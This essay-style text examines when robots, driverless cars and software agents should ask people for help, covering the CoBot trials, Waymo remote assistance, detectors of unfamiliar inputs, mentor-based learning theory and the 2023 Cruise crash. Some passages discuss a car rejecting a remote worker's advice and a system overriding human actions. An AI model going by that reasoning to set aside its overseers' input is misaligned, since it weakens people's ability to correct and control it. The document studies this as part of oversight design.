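An agent can average out the noise in an ordinary sensor by taking several readings. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that this does not work with a person, who will give the same answer again. If the agent in the example treated a second "not harmless" from the same person as fresh evidence, its estimate of the danger would rise from 68% to nearly 98%, although it had learned nothing. The same answer from a second person could justify that increase, but only if the two people's mistakes were independent, and two people looking at the same blurred image may well make the same mistake.

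Rosenthal and colleagues describe each potential helper by location, availability (the probability of getting any answer), accuracy (the probability that an answer is right) and cost of asking. A robot that ignores these factors may take the shortest route through an empty part of the building and find nobody to ask when it gets lost.

Their test problem shows how these properties affect a plan. A robot heads for one of two rooms and reaches the one it intended 75% of the time, but it can't tell which room it is in. It gains 10 points if its next move suits the room and loses 10 if it doesn't. Each room has a person who can say which room it is, and the robot loses 1 point for each answer. Without asking, the robot averages 5 points. If the helpers always answered correctly, it would average 9.

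In one version, the people are always accurate, but one answers 70% of the time and the other 40%. Calculating from these numbers shows that, oddly, the robot earns about 8.0 if it heads for the person who answers less often and 6.4 if it heads for the other. Silence is more likely in the less responsive person's room, so when the robot was trying to get there, silence suggests that it succeeded. The model also has no penalty for an unanswered question, on the grounds that someone who doesn't respond wasn't bothered by it. A real robot would lose time waiting, which might reverse the result.

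A designer rarely knows people's availability in advance, so Rosenthal and colleagues had the robot learn it as it worked. Over 5,000 simulated runs, it estimated the two availabilities at 67% and 41%. It can't always learn them exactly, because a robot that asks where it is and gets no reply can't tell who failed to answer. It divides the missed reply among all the places it might be, so it can underestimate the availability of a person who always answers if a neighbour never does.

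### The CoBots

The CoBots were four robots on wheels that ran errands in office buildings at Carnegie Mellon University. They escorted visitors, delivered spoken messages and carried objects in a basket, but had no arms. Their designers called the approach symbiotic autonomy. According to the university's Robotics Institute in *CoBot Mobile Service Robots*, this means the robots are aware of their limits in perception, physical ability and reasoning, and ask people for help on their own initiative. In return, the robots do things for the people in the building.

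#### Asking where it is

*An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes an early test in which a CoBot robot led a visitor to a series of meetings. The robot estimated its position from wifi signals and kept a large set of candidate positions. When it needed help, the visitor clicked on a map to show where they were. The robot then scattered new candidates around that point to allow for human error.

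The robot could be uncertain in two ways. Its candidate positions could be too spread out, with a standard deviation of more than two metres, or they could disagree about what it should do next. Rosenthal and colleagues compared rules based on these signs over a schedule of twelve meetings, a route of about 818 metres:

| When the robot asked | Questions | Time waiting for help | Time spent driving |
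|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 s | 1,666 s |
| Candidates too spread out | 25 | 200 s | 1,523 s |
| Candidates disagree about the next move | 38 | 304 s | 1,495 s |
| Either sign | 62 | 496 s | 1,511 s |
| Both signs together | 8 | 64 s | 1,547 s |

Every rule for asking reduced the driving time, mainly because the robot drove past fewer rooms and turnings by mistake. But each question took eight seconds, and only the strictest rule saved more time than it used. Including stops for replanning, the robot finished in 1,653 seconds under that rule and in 1,692 seconds without asking. That saving of 39 seconds is small and comes from one route, and the figures don't account for the visitor's patience. The more useful finding is that most of the questions were unnecessary. Under the strictest rule, the robot never asked in a corridor, where all its candidate positions led to the same instruction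 to keep going. An answer there would have been of little use because, as with the object in the road, it couldn't have changed the next action.

Five visitors who had never been in the building then tried the robot. Four felt it asked for help too often. Four said they would use it again, and the fifth said he would if it asked fewer questions.

#### Riding the lift

CoBots had no arms, so they could not change floors alone. *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) describes how one of them, CoBot-2, planned for this before it set off. Each stretch of the building on its map had a score based on distance, travel time, whether the robot could manage the stretch alone, and how much its passing would bother or please people nearby. The robot chose the route with the lowest total score and marked the points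 where it would need a person.

CoBot-2 needed help at three points in a lift journey. Outside the lift, it asked someone to press the up or down button, say which lift was going its way, and hold the door. Once inside, it asked someone to press the button for its floor. It might then need the person to say when the lift had reached that floor. Some requests were for actions it couldn't perform and others for information it lacked, but all were simple, and most helpers were taking the lift anyway.

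Veloso and colleagues also planned for wrong answers. If someone told CoBot-2 to get out on the wrong floor, it could detect the mistake as soon as it left the lift, plan a new route and ask for help again. An error delayed the robot by a few minutes, so it could reasonably rely on strangers whose accuracy it could not check.

Some requests let the robot manage with less sensing. To collect a parcel, the robot asked the person to put it in the robot's basket and press "Done". Pressing the button signalled that the robot could leave, so the robot did not need to recognise every object that someone might want to send.

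#### When nobody is there

This arrangement fails if the lift lobby is empty. A robot on wheels can fetch someone from an office, but this interrupts a person who was not planning to use the lift. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, surveyed 50 people about when they would accept this. For help with a lift, 60% of responses favoured checking near the lift before trying an office. For help with making coffee, 80% favoured checking the kitchen first. Most people would walk up to 15 metres to help. They were less willing if they had been asked recently, or if they arrived to find someone already there who could have helped.

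Rosenthal and Veloso turned these preferences into a rule. The robot waits at the lift for a limited time, then goes to the office with the lowest expected cost. That cost accounts for the travel, the chance that the person is in, how busy they are, how recently and how often they have helped, and the chance that they can't do the task. If the person refuses, the robot chooses another office.

It is hard to say how long the robot should wait first, because if people arrive at random at a steady rate, a longer wait gives it no more reason to leave. Rosenthal and Veloso borrowed a solution from the ski rental problem, in which a skier must choose between renting and buying skis without knowing how many more times they will ski. The standard answer is to rent until the rent paid equals the price of buying, then buy. Similarly, if fetching a helper takes three minutes, the robot waits three minutes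 and then goes. It never takes more than twice as long as going straight away would have, and it often gets help at the lift without disturbing anyone in an office.

In simulations, always waiting at the lift took an average of 5 minutes on one floor and 10 on another, while always going straight to an office took less than 3 minutes in nearly all cases. The combined rule took longer than going straight to an office but less time than waiting at the lift. Compared with going straight to an office, it reduced office visits by half on the busier floor and by 20% on the quieter one.

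In the trial with a real robot, a CoBot that only ever waited at the lift completed 66 tasks on more than one floor. It found help after about a minute on average, much sooner than expected from normal lift traffic, because people were following it or were curious about it. The novelty had worn off by the time Rosenthal and Veloso tried the combined rule, and the robot waited an average of 190 seconds before it went to look for someone. A designer who measures people's availability in the first weeks of a trial will probably overestimate it.

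#### The long record

The CoBots completed 3,199 deployments and travelled just over 1,000 kilometres between May 2011 and November 2014. *The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) reports that in more than 93% of deployments, no operator had to correct the robot's estimate of its position. This figure doesn't count help from people who pressed lift buttons or loaded baskets, so it isn't the share of work the robots finished without help.

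Among the deployments that needed a correction, more than 80% of the corrections came within the first half kilometre. Biswas and Veloso attribute this largely to operators who had entered an inaccurate starting position. In 26 cases, the robot needed a second correction, usually soon after the first, and they believe this happened because even operators often found it hard to give the right location. The operators were the project's own staff, so a designer should not assume that an expert's answer is correct.

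### After a person has acted

When a person performs an action for an agent, the agent may not know what the person did. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues studied this problem at NASA's Johnson Space Center in the 1990s, with robots that people could take over for part of a task (*Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*). A person might forget to secure a fastener that the robot expects to be secured. A more ordinary problem is a tool left at a slightly different angle, which can also make the robot's next movement go wrong.

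Their solution was for the robot to keep monitoring the task while the person did it, and to apply the same checks it would use for its own work. In one simulated example, a user has to grasp a light with the robot's left arm but moves the right arm by mistake and picks up a fire extinguisher. The software keeps waiting for the left arm to close on the light. Once the user has corrected the mistake, the software records that the right arm is also holding something, so the user can have the robot put the extinguisher down. If its usual sensor can't detect a change, the robot may be able to use another, such as a camera pointed at a switch that a person turns by hand.

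To save time, the robot rechecks only the things that the person's actions were likely to affect. Its sensors cannot detect some changes, so Kortenkamp and colleagues also list a way for the person to tell the robot about them when control passes between the two. A complete handover of this kind therefore needs both a request from the agent and a report back from the person.

### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

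A driverless taxi usually sends its requests for help to someone far away. Waymo's remote workers are what Rosenthal and colleagues call sensors, because they supply an observation while the car keeps control of the driving.

A person helping a CoBot in a lift lobby can step to one side for a better view, but a remote worker sees only what the car transmits, so a lorry that blocks the camera also blocks the worker's view. Remote assistance therefore works much better when the car can't interpret its data than when it lacks the data. The worker's errors may also resemble the car's, because glare or rain on the lens affects both. A remote worker also can't move a traffic cone or shut a door, so a company needs people in the field as well, such as the retrieval crews Smith mentions in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*.

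The belief update explains why a car can be right to reject advice. If the car's sensors make it 99.9% sure that something dangerous is ahead, and a worker who is right 95% of the time answers "harmless", the chance of danger falls only to about 98%, so the car should stay where it is. Zilberstein similarly suggests that a robust system should override human actions that would lead to a dead end. But a car that rejects everything the worker proposes remains stuck. Smith, who writes about the law of automated driving, speculates that this could explain why cars stopped during San Francisco's power cut.

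Staffing puts a rough limit on how often the cars can request help. Waymo's figure is about 70 workers for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all the cars were on the road and we assume each request took a worker one minute, the staff could handle at most one request per car every 43 minutes. Cars on the road could request help more often if many others were parked. Even so, the ratio works only if the cars handle most situations alone and don't all need help at once.

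A car's level of autonomy depends partly on what it does while it waits for a human to answer. Under SAE J3016, the standard scale of driving automation, a level 4 system must be able to reach a safe condition without a person, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith argues that a car fits level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits or reaches a state of minimal risk. He thinks level 3 is arguably the better label for a car that pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, even if both cars ask the same question equally often.

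A CoBot that found one office empty could try the next, but a car that lost its connection could not reach any remote worker. The car therefore needs a fallback plan that works without human help, at least until a crew arrives.

### Logins, locked files and tests that need a person

Software agents have the same gaps. An agent investigating why a website crashes may need an error log on a server it can't access. It may be unable to tell from a screenshot whether a strange layout is a fault or deliberate. Or it may know which setting to change but lack the password for the account. Some of the stops in Anthropic's data on Claude Code were due to missing credentials or access.

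Software can make these gaps hard to tell apart. Some services give the same "not found" reply whether a file doesn't exist or the agent has no permission to see it. An agent that takes the reply literally may create a second copy of the file, or report that the work was never done. The agent can prevent this by asking the user a short question, such as whether the file exists and who can open it.

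Some tests need a human body or a particular device. An agent that writes a phone app can run many tests on a simulated phone, but it can't feel whether the vibration is too strong. If a bug appears only on a user's own printer, somebody has to print a page and look at it. The agent's request should name the exact step and the result to report, as CoBot-2 did when it asked which lift was going up. For example, "Print page 2 and tell me whether the right-hand column is cut off" is more useful than "please test the printing".

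Kortenkamp and colleagues' problem of the unseen action also arises when a user logs in for an agent. OpenAI's Operator did not record the password a user typed, so it could not assume that the login had worked. The user might have mistyped the password, signed in to a different account or closed a window. An agent in this position should reread the page before continuing.

### What better hardware would change

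One could object that these agents are just poorly equipped, and that they would not need to ask if the robot had an arm, the car had better cameras and the software agent had more tools.

This is right for some gaps, and the CoBots provide evidence. In 2014, they switched to a method of working out their position that allowed for unmapped furniture and people. The papers collected in Veloso (2017), in *Transparency in Robot Autonomy*, report that the average distance between operator interventions rose from 4.79 to 8.13 kilometres. On the floor with a large atrium, where people often moved the tables and chairs, it rose from 0.62 to 4.42 kilometres. The two methods ran in different periods, so other changes may have contributed. CoBot-2's developers also taught it to read the floor number inside the lift with its camera, and it asked a person only if that failed.

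An agent can also get a missing observation from another agent instead of a person. Veloso and her colleagues had each CoBot message the others when it found a corridor blocked or an office door closed, and the scheduler then changed their routes or delayed the delivery. These messages replaced some questions that the robots might otherwise have asked people.

None of these improvements helped a CoBot press a button. As Rosenthal and Veloso point out, a robot without the right hardware can't perform the action even under human control. An arm would fill that gap, and the designer can weigh its price against the burden of asking for help. Asking may be the better choice for years if people are already at the lift and willing to help, but in an empty warehouse at night, the arm is probably better.

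Improving an agent's abilities does not give it access. A robot with an excellent arm still can't enter a locked office without a key, and a more capable language model still doesn't know its user's password. These gaps close only when someone grants access, and that person may have good reasons to refuse or to grant it for one occasion only. A designer can tell whether an agent lacks ability or access by asking what a skilled human worker would need in its place. A worker could press the lift button straight away, so the CoBot's gap there is physical, but would have to ask for the office key, so that gap is one of access.

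## When the situation is one the designers did not anticipate

Designers can list most of the actions a robot cannot perform and most of the accounts a software agent cannot open, but nobody can list every way a situation might differ from the ones the designers had in mind. In an unanticipated situation, an agent may have working sensors, every ability it needs and permission to act, but no rule or experience that fits. It may also fail to detect that anything is unusual.

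### Why no list of conditions is complete

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wanted programs to decide what to do by logical deduction from stored facts, which requires knowing when an action will work. In *Circumscription*, he gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Each added condition makes the rule harder to apply, yet anyone can still think of one that is missing. McCarthy calls this the qualification problem.

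He illustrates it with a puzzle in which six people have to cross a river in a boat that seats two. An uncooperative solver suggests walking to a bridge upstream. When you rule out bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter. When you give up and explain the intended solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak, lack oars or be swallowed by a sea monster. The puzzle's wording rules out none of these possibilities, and each time you rule one out, the solver can raise another.

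McCarthy's answer is a rule of conjecture that he calls circumscription. The program assumes that nothing can stop the boat from working except what follows from the facts it has. If no obstacle follows, it concludes that the boat will work. If new facts include a leak, it withdraws that conclusion. Standard logic does not allow the withdrawal, because adding a premise never cancels something already proved.

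Everyone accepts this assumption by convention in a puzzle, but McCarthy notes that it is only a hypothesis at a real river. A program could act on it at once or first look for more facts, for example by asking a person who knows the river. Circumscription does not determine which it should do.

McCarthy argues that probabilities don't solve the problem, because people usually don't consider bridges or sea monsters at all and so have no probability to assign to them. An agent's estimate of *p*, its chance of deciding wrongly, has the same gap. If the agent adds up the chances of a missing oar, a broken rowlock and a leak, its estimate covers only those three causes. The designer can add an allowance for everything else, but has little to base it on except how often the agent has met surprises before.

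### Doubts and confident errors

Sometimes an agent has doubts about an unfamiliar situation. Its estimate of *p* then rises, and the basic rule can lead it to ask a human.

At other times, the agent wrongly fits the new situation into a familiar category and assigns that category a high probability. In 2017, Lakkaraju and colleagues gave the example of a classifier trained to tell dogs from cats using only pictures of black dogs and of white or brown cats. It may learn to go by colour alone, since colour separates the two groups perfectly. It will then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

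Any rule that relies on the agent's own uncertainty fails when the agent is confident but wrong. In the delivery example, the dispatcher is wrong 2% of the time, a wrong delivery causes a loss of 200, and the total cost of asking is 8. The agent estimates a 1% chance of error for each of 1,000 deliveries. This estimate is correct for 999 of them, but two depots swapped names overnight, so the true chance of error for the remaining delivery is 90%.

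The agent will act alone all 1,000 times. Raising the stakes makes no difference, because the agent estimates its own error rate to be lower than the dispatcher's. Lowering the threshold for asking doesn't help much either. The unusual delivery looks the same as the others, so a threshold low enough to make the agent ask about it would make the agent ask about all 1,000, at a total cost of 8,000, to avoid one mistake that costs 200.

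The warning therefore has to come from something other than the agent's confidence. A designer can write explicit limits in advance, compare each input with earlier ones, or use records of human corrections.

### Checking explicit limits

Engineers who work on driving automation use the term operational design domain for the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work alone. These might include certain mapped streets, a maximum speed and no heavy snow. To turn these conditions into a handover rule, the designer defines each one as something the agent can measure. The agent monitors those measurements and hands over, or moves to a safe state, when it is about to cross a limit. It has to react early enough for a person to take in the situation.

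Software agents can have similar limits, such as the folders they may change, the largest payment they may make or the file formats their developers tested.

A check against preset limits works however confident the agent is. A car that is 99% sure the road ahead is clear will still hand over control if the fog is thicker than its limit allows. Such checks can therefore catch confident errors, provided the designers set a limit for the cause.

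The qualification problem applies to this list too. A car can be on a permitted street, in good weather and below its maximum speed when something happens that no entry covers. The check also depends on accurate measurements. A car that misjudges its position may leave its permitted area without detecting it. Tighter limits reduce both risks, but they also make the agent stop or ask in more ordinary situations.

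### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector flags unfamiliar inputs without needing a list of what might go wrong. One simple version represents each situation as a set of numbers, finds the most similar situation in the agent's past, and raises an alarm if the distance between the two exceeds a threshold.

Whether the detector notices a white dog depends on which numbers it uses. If they describe shape as well as colour, the dog is some distance from every animal in the training pictures. If they describe only colour, the dog is very close to a white cat, and the detector misses it for the same reason the classifier does.

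#### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when new situations are rare. Suppose 1 situation in 1,000 is new, and a detector catches 90% of those but also raises an alarm in 2% of familiar situations. In 100,000 situations, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 new situations | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 familiar situations | 1,998 | 97,902 |

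The detector raises 2,088 alarms, but only 90 are real, so a person who answers all of them will deal with about 22 false alarms for each real one.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the costs. At 8 per question, answering every alarm costs 16,704, or about 186 for each new situation found. If we ignore any effect on the familiar cases, asking is worthwhile only if the person's help in a new situation saves more than 186 on average. The delivery agent can lose at most 200 on a wrong delivery, so asking would barely be worthwhile even if the agent were almost certain to fail without help. If a mistake could injure someone, 186 is small by comparison. But people who see mostly false alarms may start to answer without looking carefully, which raises *h*, their chance of deciding wrongly.

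Catching more of the new situations hardly changes the proportion of alarms that are real. A detector that caught all 100 would raise it only to 4.8%. Reducing false alarms has a much bigger effect. If the false-alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.09%, half the alarms would be real.

Another option is to run a second detector on everything the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, 81 real alarms and about 40 false ones would remain, so two-thirds would be real. But the pair would miss 19 of the 100 new situations instead of 10. Two detectors that learned from the same data are also likely to make some of the same mistakes.

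An agent can check an alarm before sending it to a person. A car can slow down and look again, and a software agent can reread a page or run a harmless test. These checks filter out some false alarms. Even a correct alarm may be unimportant, because an unfamiliar situation isn't always dangerous. For example, a bus with an unusual paint scheme may be new to a car that already has a good rule for buses.

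### Learning from human corrections

People can also find an agent's confident errors by checking its work. To do this efficiently, Lakkaraju and colleagues grouped inputs with similar features and confidence scores, asked a person to label a few inputs from each group, and then sampled more from the groups where errors had appeared. This works because confident errors tend to cluster. If a classifier mislabels one white dog, it will probably mislabel others.

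Random checks find such errors much more slowly. If a person reviewed a random 1% of the 100,000 situations above, the sample would on average contain only one of the 100 new ones.

In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues extended the idea to agents that take actions. They studied agents that learn in a simulator and then make mistakes in the real world because their description of a situation lacks an important feature. They called these situations blind spots. A person demonstrates the task or corrects the agent, and a model uses this feedback to predict where else the agent is likely to go wrong. The agent can then ask for help there.

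The feedback is hard to interpret because two different situations may look identical to the agent, and the person may approve an action in one and correct it in the other. Ramakrishnan and colleagues treated the conflicting feedback as noise and estimated which situations were probably blind spots.

#### Using inconsistent feedback as a clue

*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of conflict to work out what the agent is missing. Its example is a robot that delivers packages on a campus and needs approval or supervision to cross a road. The robot considers only how many vehicles are nearby, while the person also considers visibility, the time of day and the weather, so the person's answers look inconsistent to the robot.

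Their method has four steps:

1. The robot records how the person responds to each action in each situation.
2. It assumes that the person responds the same way to the same situation, apart from occasional slips.
3. It flags any situation in which it cannot predict the response to an action with enough confidence.
4. It searches the sensor data it has not been using for a feature that separates the different responses, and adds that feature to its model.

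For instance, the person might approve half of the robot's attempts to open a door and reject the other half. Once the robot takes into account whether each door is light or heavy, it finds that the person approved every attempt on a light door and rejected every attempt on a heavy one. Slips by the person would be a very unlikely explanation for the even split. If the person slipped in 5% of responses, the chance of ten or more slips in 20 responses would be about 1 in 90 million.

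Basich and colleagues tested this in simulation with a robot using a "competence-aware system", which also learns how much to do alone. The robot correctly identified the features the simulated person used, and it operated more efficiently than a robot with a fixed set of features.

A real person may be less consistent, and two supervisors may disagree. The method can also find only features that the robot's sensors supply. A robot that cannot detect ice will never learn that ice explains the rejections, though it can still keep asking at that crossing.

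Every method in this group needs people to look at decisions the agent was sure about. If the robot wrongly crosses a road when nobody is watching, nobody corrects it. As with the agents Saketos and colleagues studied, overconfidence prevents the feedback that would reduce it. The first correction may also come too late if the first mistake does irreparable damage.

### The theory of asking a mentor

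In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied how an agent could learn without making irreparable mistakes. Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees try every kind of behaviour and keep what works, which would be unsafe for a surgical robot. The agent in the paper can instead ask a human mentor before it acts.

#### The setting and the assumptions

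The agent works for *T* rounds. In each round, it observes a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding a catastrophe, which here means any irreparable harm. The agent never learns these probabilities, and its only feedback comes from the mentor.

The chance of avoiding a catastrophe in every round is the product of the chances for each round. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero as the number of rounds, *T*, grows. They also require the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor for help to approach zero, so that it eventually works almost alone.

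One approach assumes that the agent's mentor follows a fixed policy, not necessarily the best one, and that advice carries over between similar situations. The second assumption is called local generalization. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a different situation, the safety of its choice differs from that of the mentor's choice by at most a constant *K* times the distance between the two situations.

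#### What they prove

Plaut and colleagues prove that these assumptions are not enough to avoid catastrophe. In the worst case, any agent is almost certain to cause one if the share of decisions on which it asks the mentor for help approaches zero, even if the mentor never would.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in another, so the agent has to guess in any section where it hasn't asked.

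Suppose a million rounds are spread evenly over 10,000 sections, *K* is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 90% of the sections contain no question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of those. Each wrong action adds an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The outlook improves if the mentor's policy comes from a known family that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. The technical condition is that the family has a finite Littlestone dimension or, if no small set of situations is too likely to come up, a finite VC dimension. Both are standard measures of how varied a family's decisions can be. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case:

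1. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight and uses the weights to choose one.
2. It finds the most similar situation in which the mentor took the action that this policy recommends.
3. If even that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor and copies the answer. Otherwise, it follows the policy.
4. It also asks at random from time to time, and reduces the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor.

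Adjusting the weights limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each one can be. Together, they make both the total extra risk and the share of decisions the agent asks about approach zero.

A useful agent must do more than stay safe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to an agent that also has to earn rewards, in a world where it cannot undo some actions or start again. They compare the agent and the mentor from the same starting point, so an agent that ruins its situation gets no credit for making the best of what remains. They prove that the agent's average reward per round approaches the mentor's, while the share of rounds in which it asks for help approaches zero.

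#### How often the agent has to ask

The limit on questions depends heavily on *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Apart from constant factors, the 2025 result limits the share of rounds with a question to *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)). After a million rounds, this gives:

| Dimensions (*n*) | Limit on the share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

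With ten dimensions, the limit would not fall to 10% until the agent had completed 10²² rounds. The number of rounds grows so quickly because the agent needs advice from all over the space of possible situations, which expands with every dimension. These are upper limits, so an agent might ask less often in practice. Plaut and colleagues' agent starts with no data, and they expect that existing data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

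#### Where the assumptions may fail

The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor is unsafe. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one. But in an unprecedented situation, the mentor may be guessing too. The model also assumes that the mentor answers every question before the agent has to act, but users of Electric Elves often failed to answer in time.

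The agent also has to measure the distance between situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. In their example, two spots on an X-ray that are 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide would normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk rose sharply above 3 mm, a measure of distance based on size alone would wrongly treat the two as similar.

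Finally, the model assumes that the agent observes everything relevant to its situation. An agent that cannot see a person under its wheels may match the scene to a familiar one and carry on without asking. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it takes too much computation. Their results are better evidence that an agent could in principle learn to act safely with help than that any current agent can.

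### A rover that waits and a car that moved

An agent can respond to trouble without identifying its cause. Zilberstein notes that the Mars rover Curiosity may stop and wait for instructions when, for example, its wheels meet high resistance. The unexpected resistance is reason enough to stop, so the rover doesn't have to work out whether soft ground, a rock or a failing motor caused it.

The rover's safe mode works the same way. Waiting does relatively little harm on Mars, where there is no traffic to block and nobody nearby to hurt. The rover is a type I system, so it cannot work out for itself that it will remain recoverable. Zilberstein points out that its designers may be able to show this using knowledge the rover doesn't have.

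#### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The car, run by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, then hit her too. It had no passengers, and nobody was continuously supervising it remotely.

Much of the public evidence comes from two reports published together, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise commissioned the investigation, and Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the two reports into one timeline:

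| Time relative to the car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 4.8 seconds before | The paths the software predicts for the other car and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision, but it does not consider one. |
| 2.9 seconds before | The other car hits the pedestrian. |
| 0.8 seconds before | She enters the Cruise car's lane. Braking immediately would have avoided contact. |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software identifies a side impact. |
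| 1.78 seconds after | The car stops with her underneath. |
| 1.83 seconds after | The car starts to pull over. |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already moving. |
| 5.8 seconds after | Wheel slip causes the software to slow the car to a stop. |
| 8.8 seconds after | The car comes to rest. |

The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise acknowledged that the car had mistaken a frontal collision for a side collision.

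It is less clear how much harm the pull-over added, because the car had already run over her. California's motor vehicle department said the pull-over "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury" (quoted in Cruise, 2024, a report filed with a state regulator). Fortune (2024) attributes severe injuries to the dragging, and Koopman concludes that the car's response made a bad situation worse.

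Analysts also disagree about the first impact. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the crash. Koopman argues that it had enough information to recognise a dangerous situation developing in the next lane. The decision to move again is a separate matter because the car had already stopped.

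#### A fallback based on the wrong diagnosis

The pull-over was a safety measure meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman notes that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which isn't necessarily the safest option. Moving to the kerb may make sense after a side collision, but it was the wrong response with a person under the car. An agent that selects a fallback based on its own diagnosis will select the wrong one when the diagnosis is wrong.

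Limiting where, how fast and in what weather the car could drive would probably not have helped. The car never exceeded 19.1 mph on a street with a 25 mph limit, and the reports named no environmental factor as a cause. The car's behaviour also showed no sign of uncertainty, since it moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping.

The car had evidence that something was wrong, because it had been tracking a pedestrian who then disappeared from its model. Fox Business reports that a side camera showed her feet and lower legs until the car stopped, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. The car also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

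Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved without at least an override from remote staff. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, so if the car had waited about three more seconds, they would have had a view before it moved. Whether they would have kept it from moving depends on their instructions and authority, but according to Koopman they seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately.

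Two of the car's other responses worked better. It braked for an object it could not identify because the object might have been a person. Later, the wheel slip made it stop early; otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Like Curiosity's response to resistance in its wheels, neither required a correct diagnosis. A software agent can use the same kind of check. If it expects a command to delete ten files but finds that the command matches 4,000, it should stop and ask, even if it has a plausible explanation for the difference.

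A self-driving car can't stop and wait for a person after every small surprise, because stopped cars can block city streets. Cruise's cars caused friction with San Francisco by obstructing traffic and emergency services, and Waymo's cars added to congestion while they waited for answers during the 2025 power cut.

An unexplained impact is different because the possible harm is so great. Suppose a minute's wait does 50 units of harm and driving on with someone under the car does 1,000,000. Waiting is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing this. A designer can make that comparison in advance and require the car to stay still after any impact until a person has looked, whatever kind of collision its software identifies.

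## When the task is too complex to plan or check alone

A chess program has the full board position and all the rules, including what counts as winning. In most positions it still can't determine the best move with certainty, because the game could continue in too many ways to check. An agent with this problem has the information it needs, but it lacks the time or computing power to turn that information into a good plan, or it makes too many mistakes to carry out a long one.

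Chess also shows why complexity alone is a poor reason to hand a decision to a person. Programs now play much better than people, so a program that passed its hardest moves to a person would lose more games. In the basic rule, a hard problem raises *p*, the agent's chance of deciding wrongly, but it usually also raises *h*, the person's chance.

### Why planning is hard even when the agent knows the rules

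A thermostat's designer can write down its whole plan in advance, because it only has to turn the heating on at one temperature and off at another. *Autonomous Systems* points out that nobody does this for a chess robot, which has to plan as it plays.

How hard planning is depends heavily on what the agent can observe. In a Markov decision process, the planning model that Friday used, the agent sees the true state. The best action then depends only on that state and the number of steps left, so a planner can fill in a table of best actions by working backwards from the last step. This takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

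If the state is hidden, the agent has to choose based on everything it has done and observed so far. Suppose it has two possible actions at each step and two possible observations after each action. A five-step plan must specify an action for each of 31 possible histories, so there are about 2.1 billion possible plans. For ten steps, the number of plans has 308 digits.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best plan with hidden states is PSPACE-complete. This is stronger evidence of difficulty than the large number of possible plans, because a clever method might avoid trying them all. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. "Complete" means that this problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, so a fast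 method for it would give a fast method for them all. Computer scientists generally doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

Planning ahead probably doesn't solve the problem either. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that, even after unlimited preparation, an agent most likely can't follow an optimal policy with only polynomial time and memory while it works.

A designer could settle for a policy short enough to write down. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* finds that this puts the problem in a lower complexity class, but finding the best small policy is still very hard. Checking a given small policy by calculating exactly how well it would perform is also hard, but estimating its performance is much easier. If the agent can simulate the task, 1,000 runs will usually give a plan's chance of success to within about three percentage points.

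#### What the result implies about people

These results concern exact answers to the hardest cases as problems grow. A particular problem may be easy, and a plan slightly worse than the best is often good enough.

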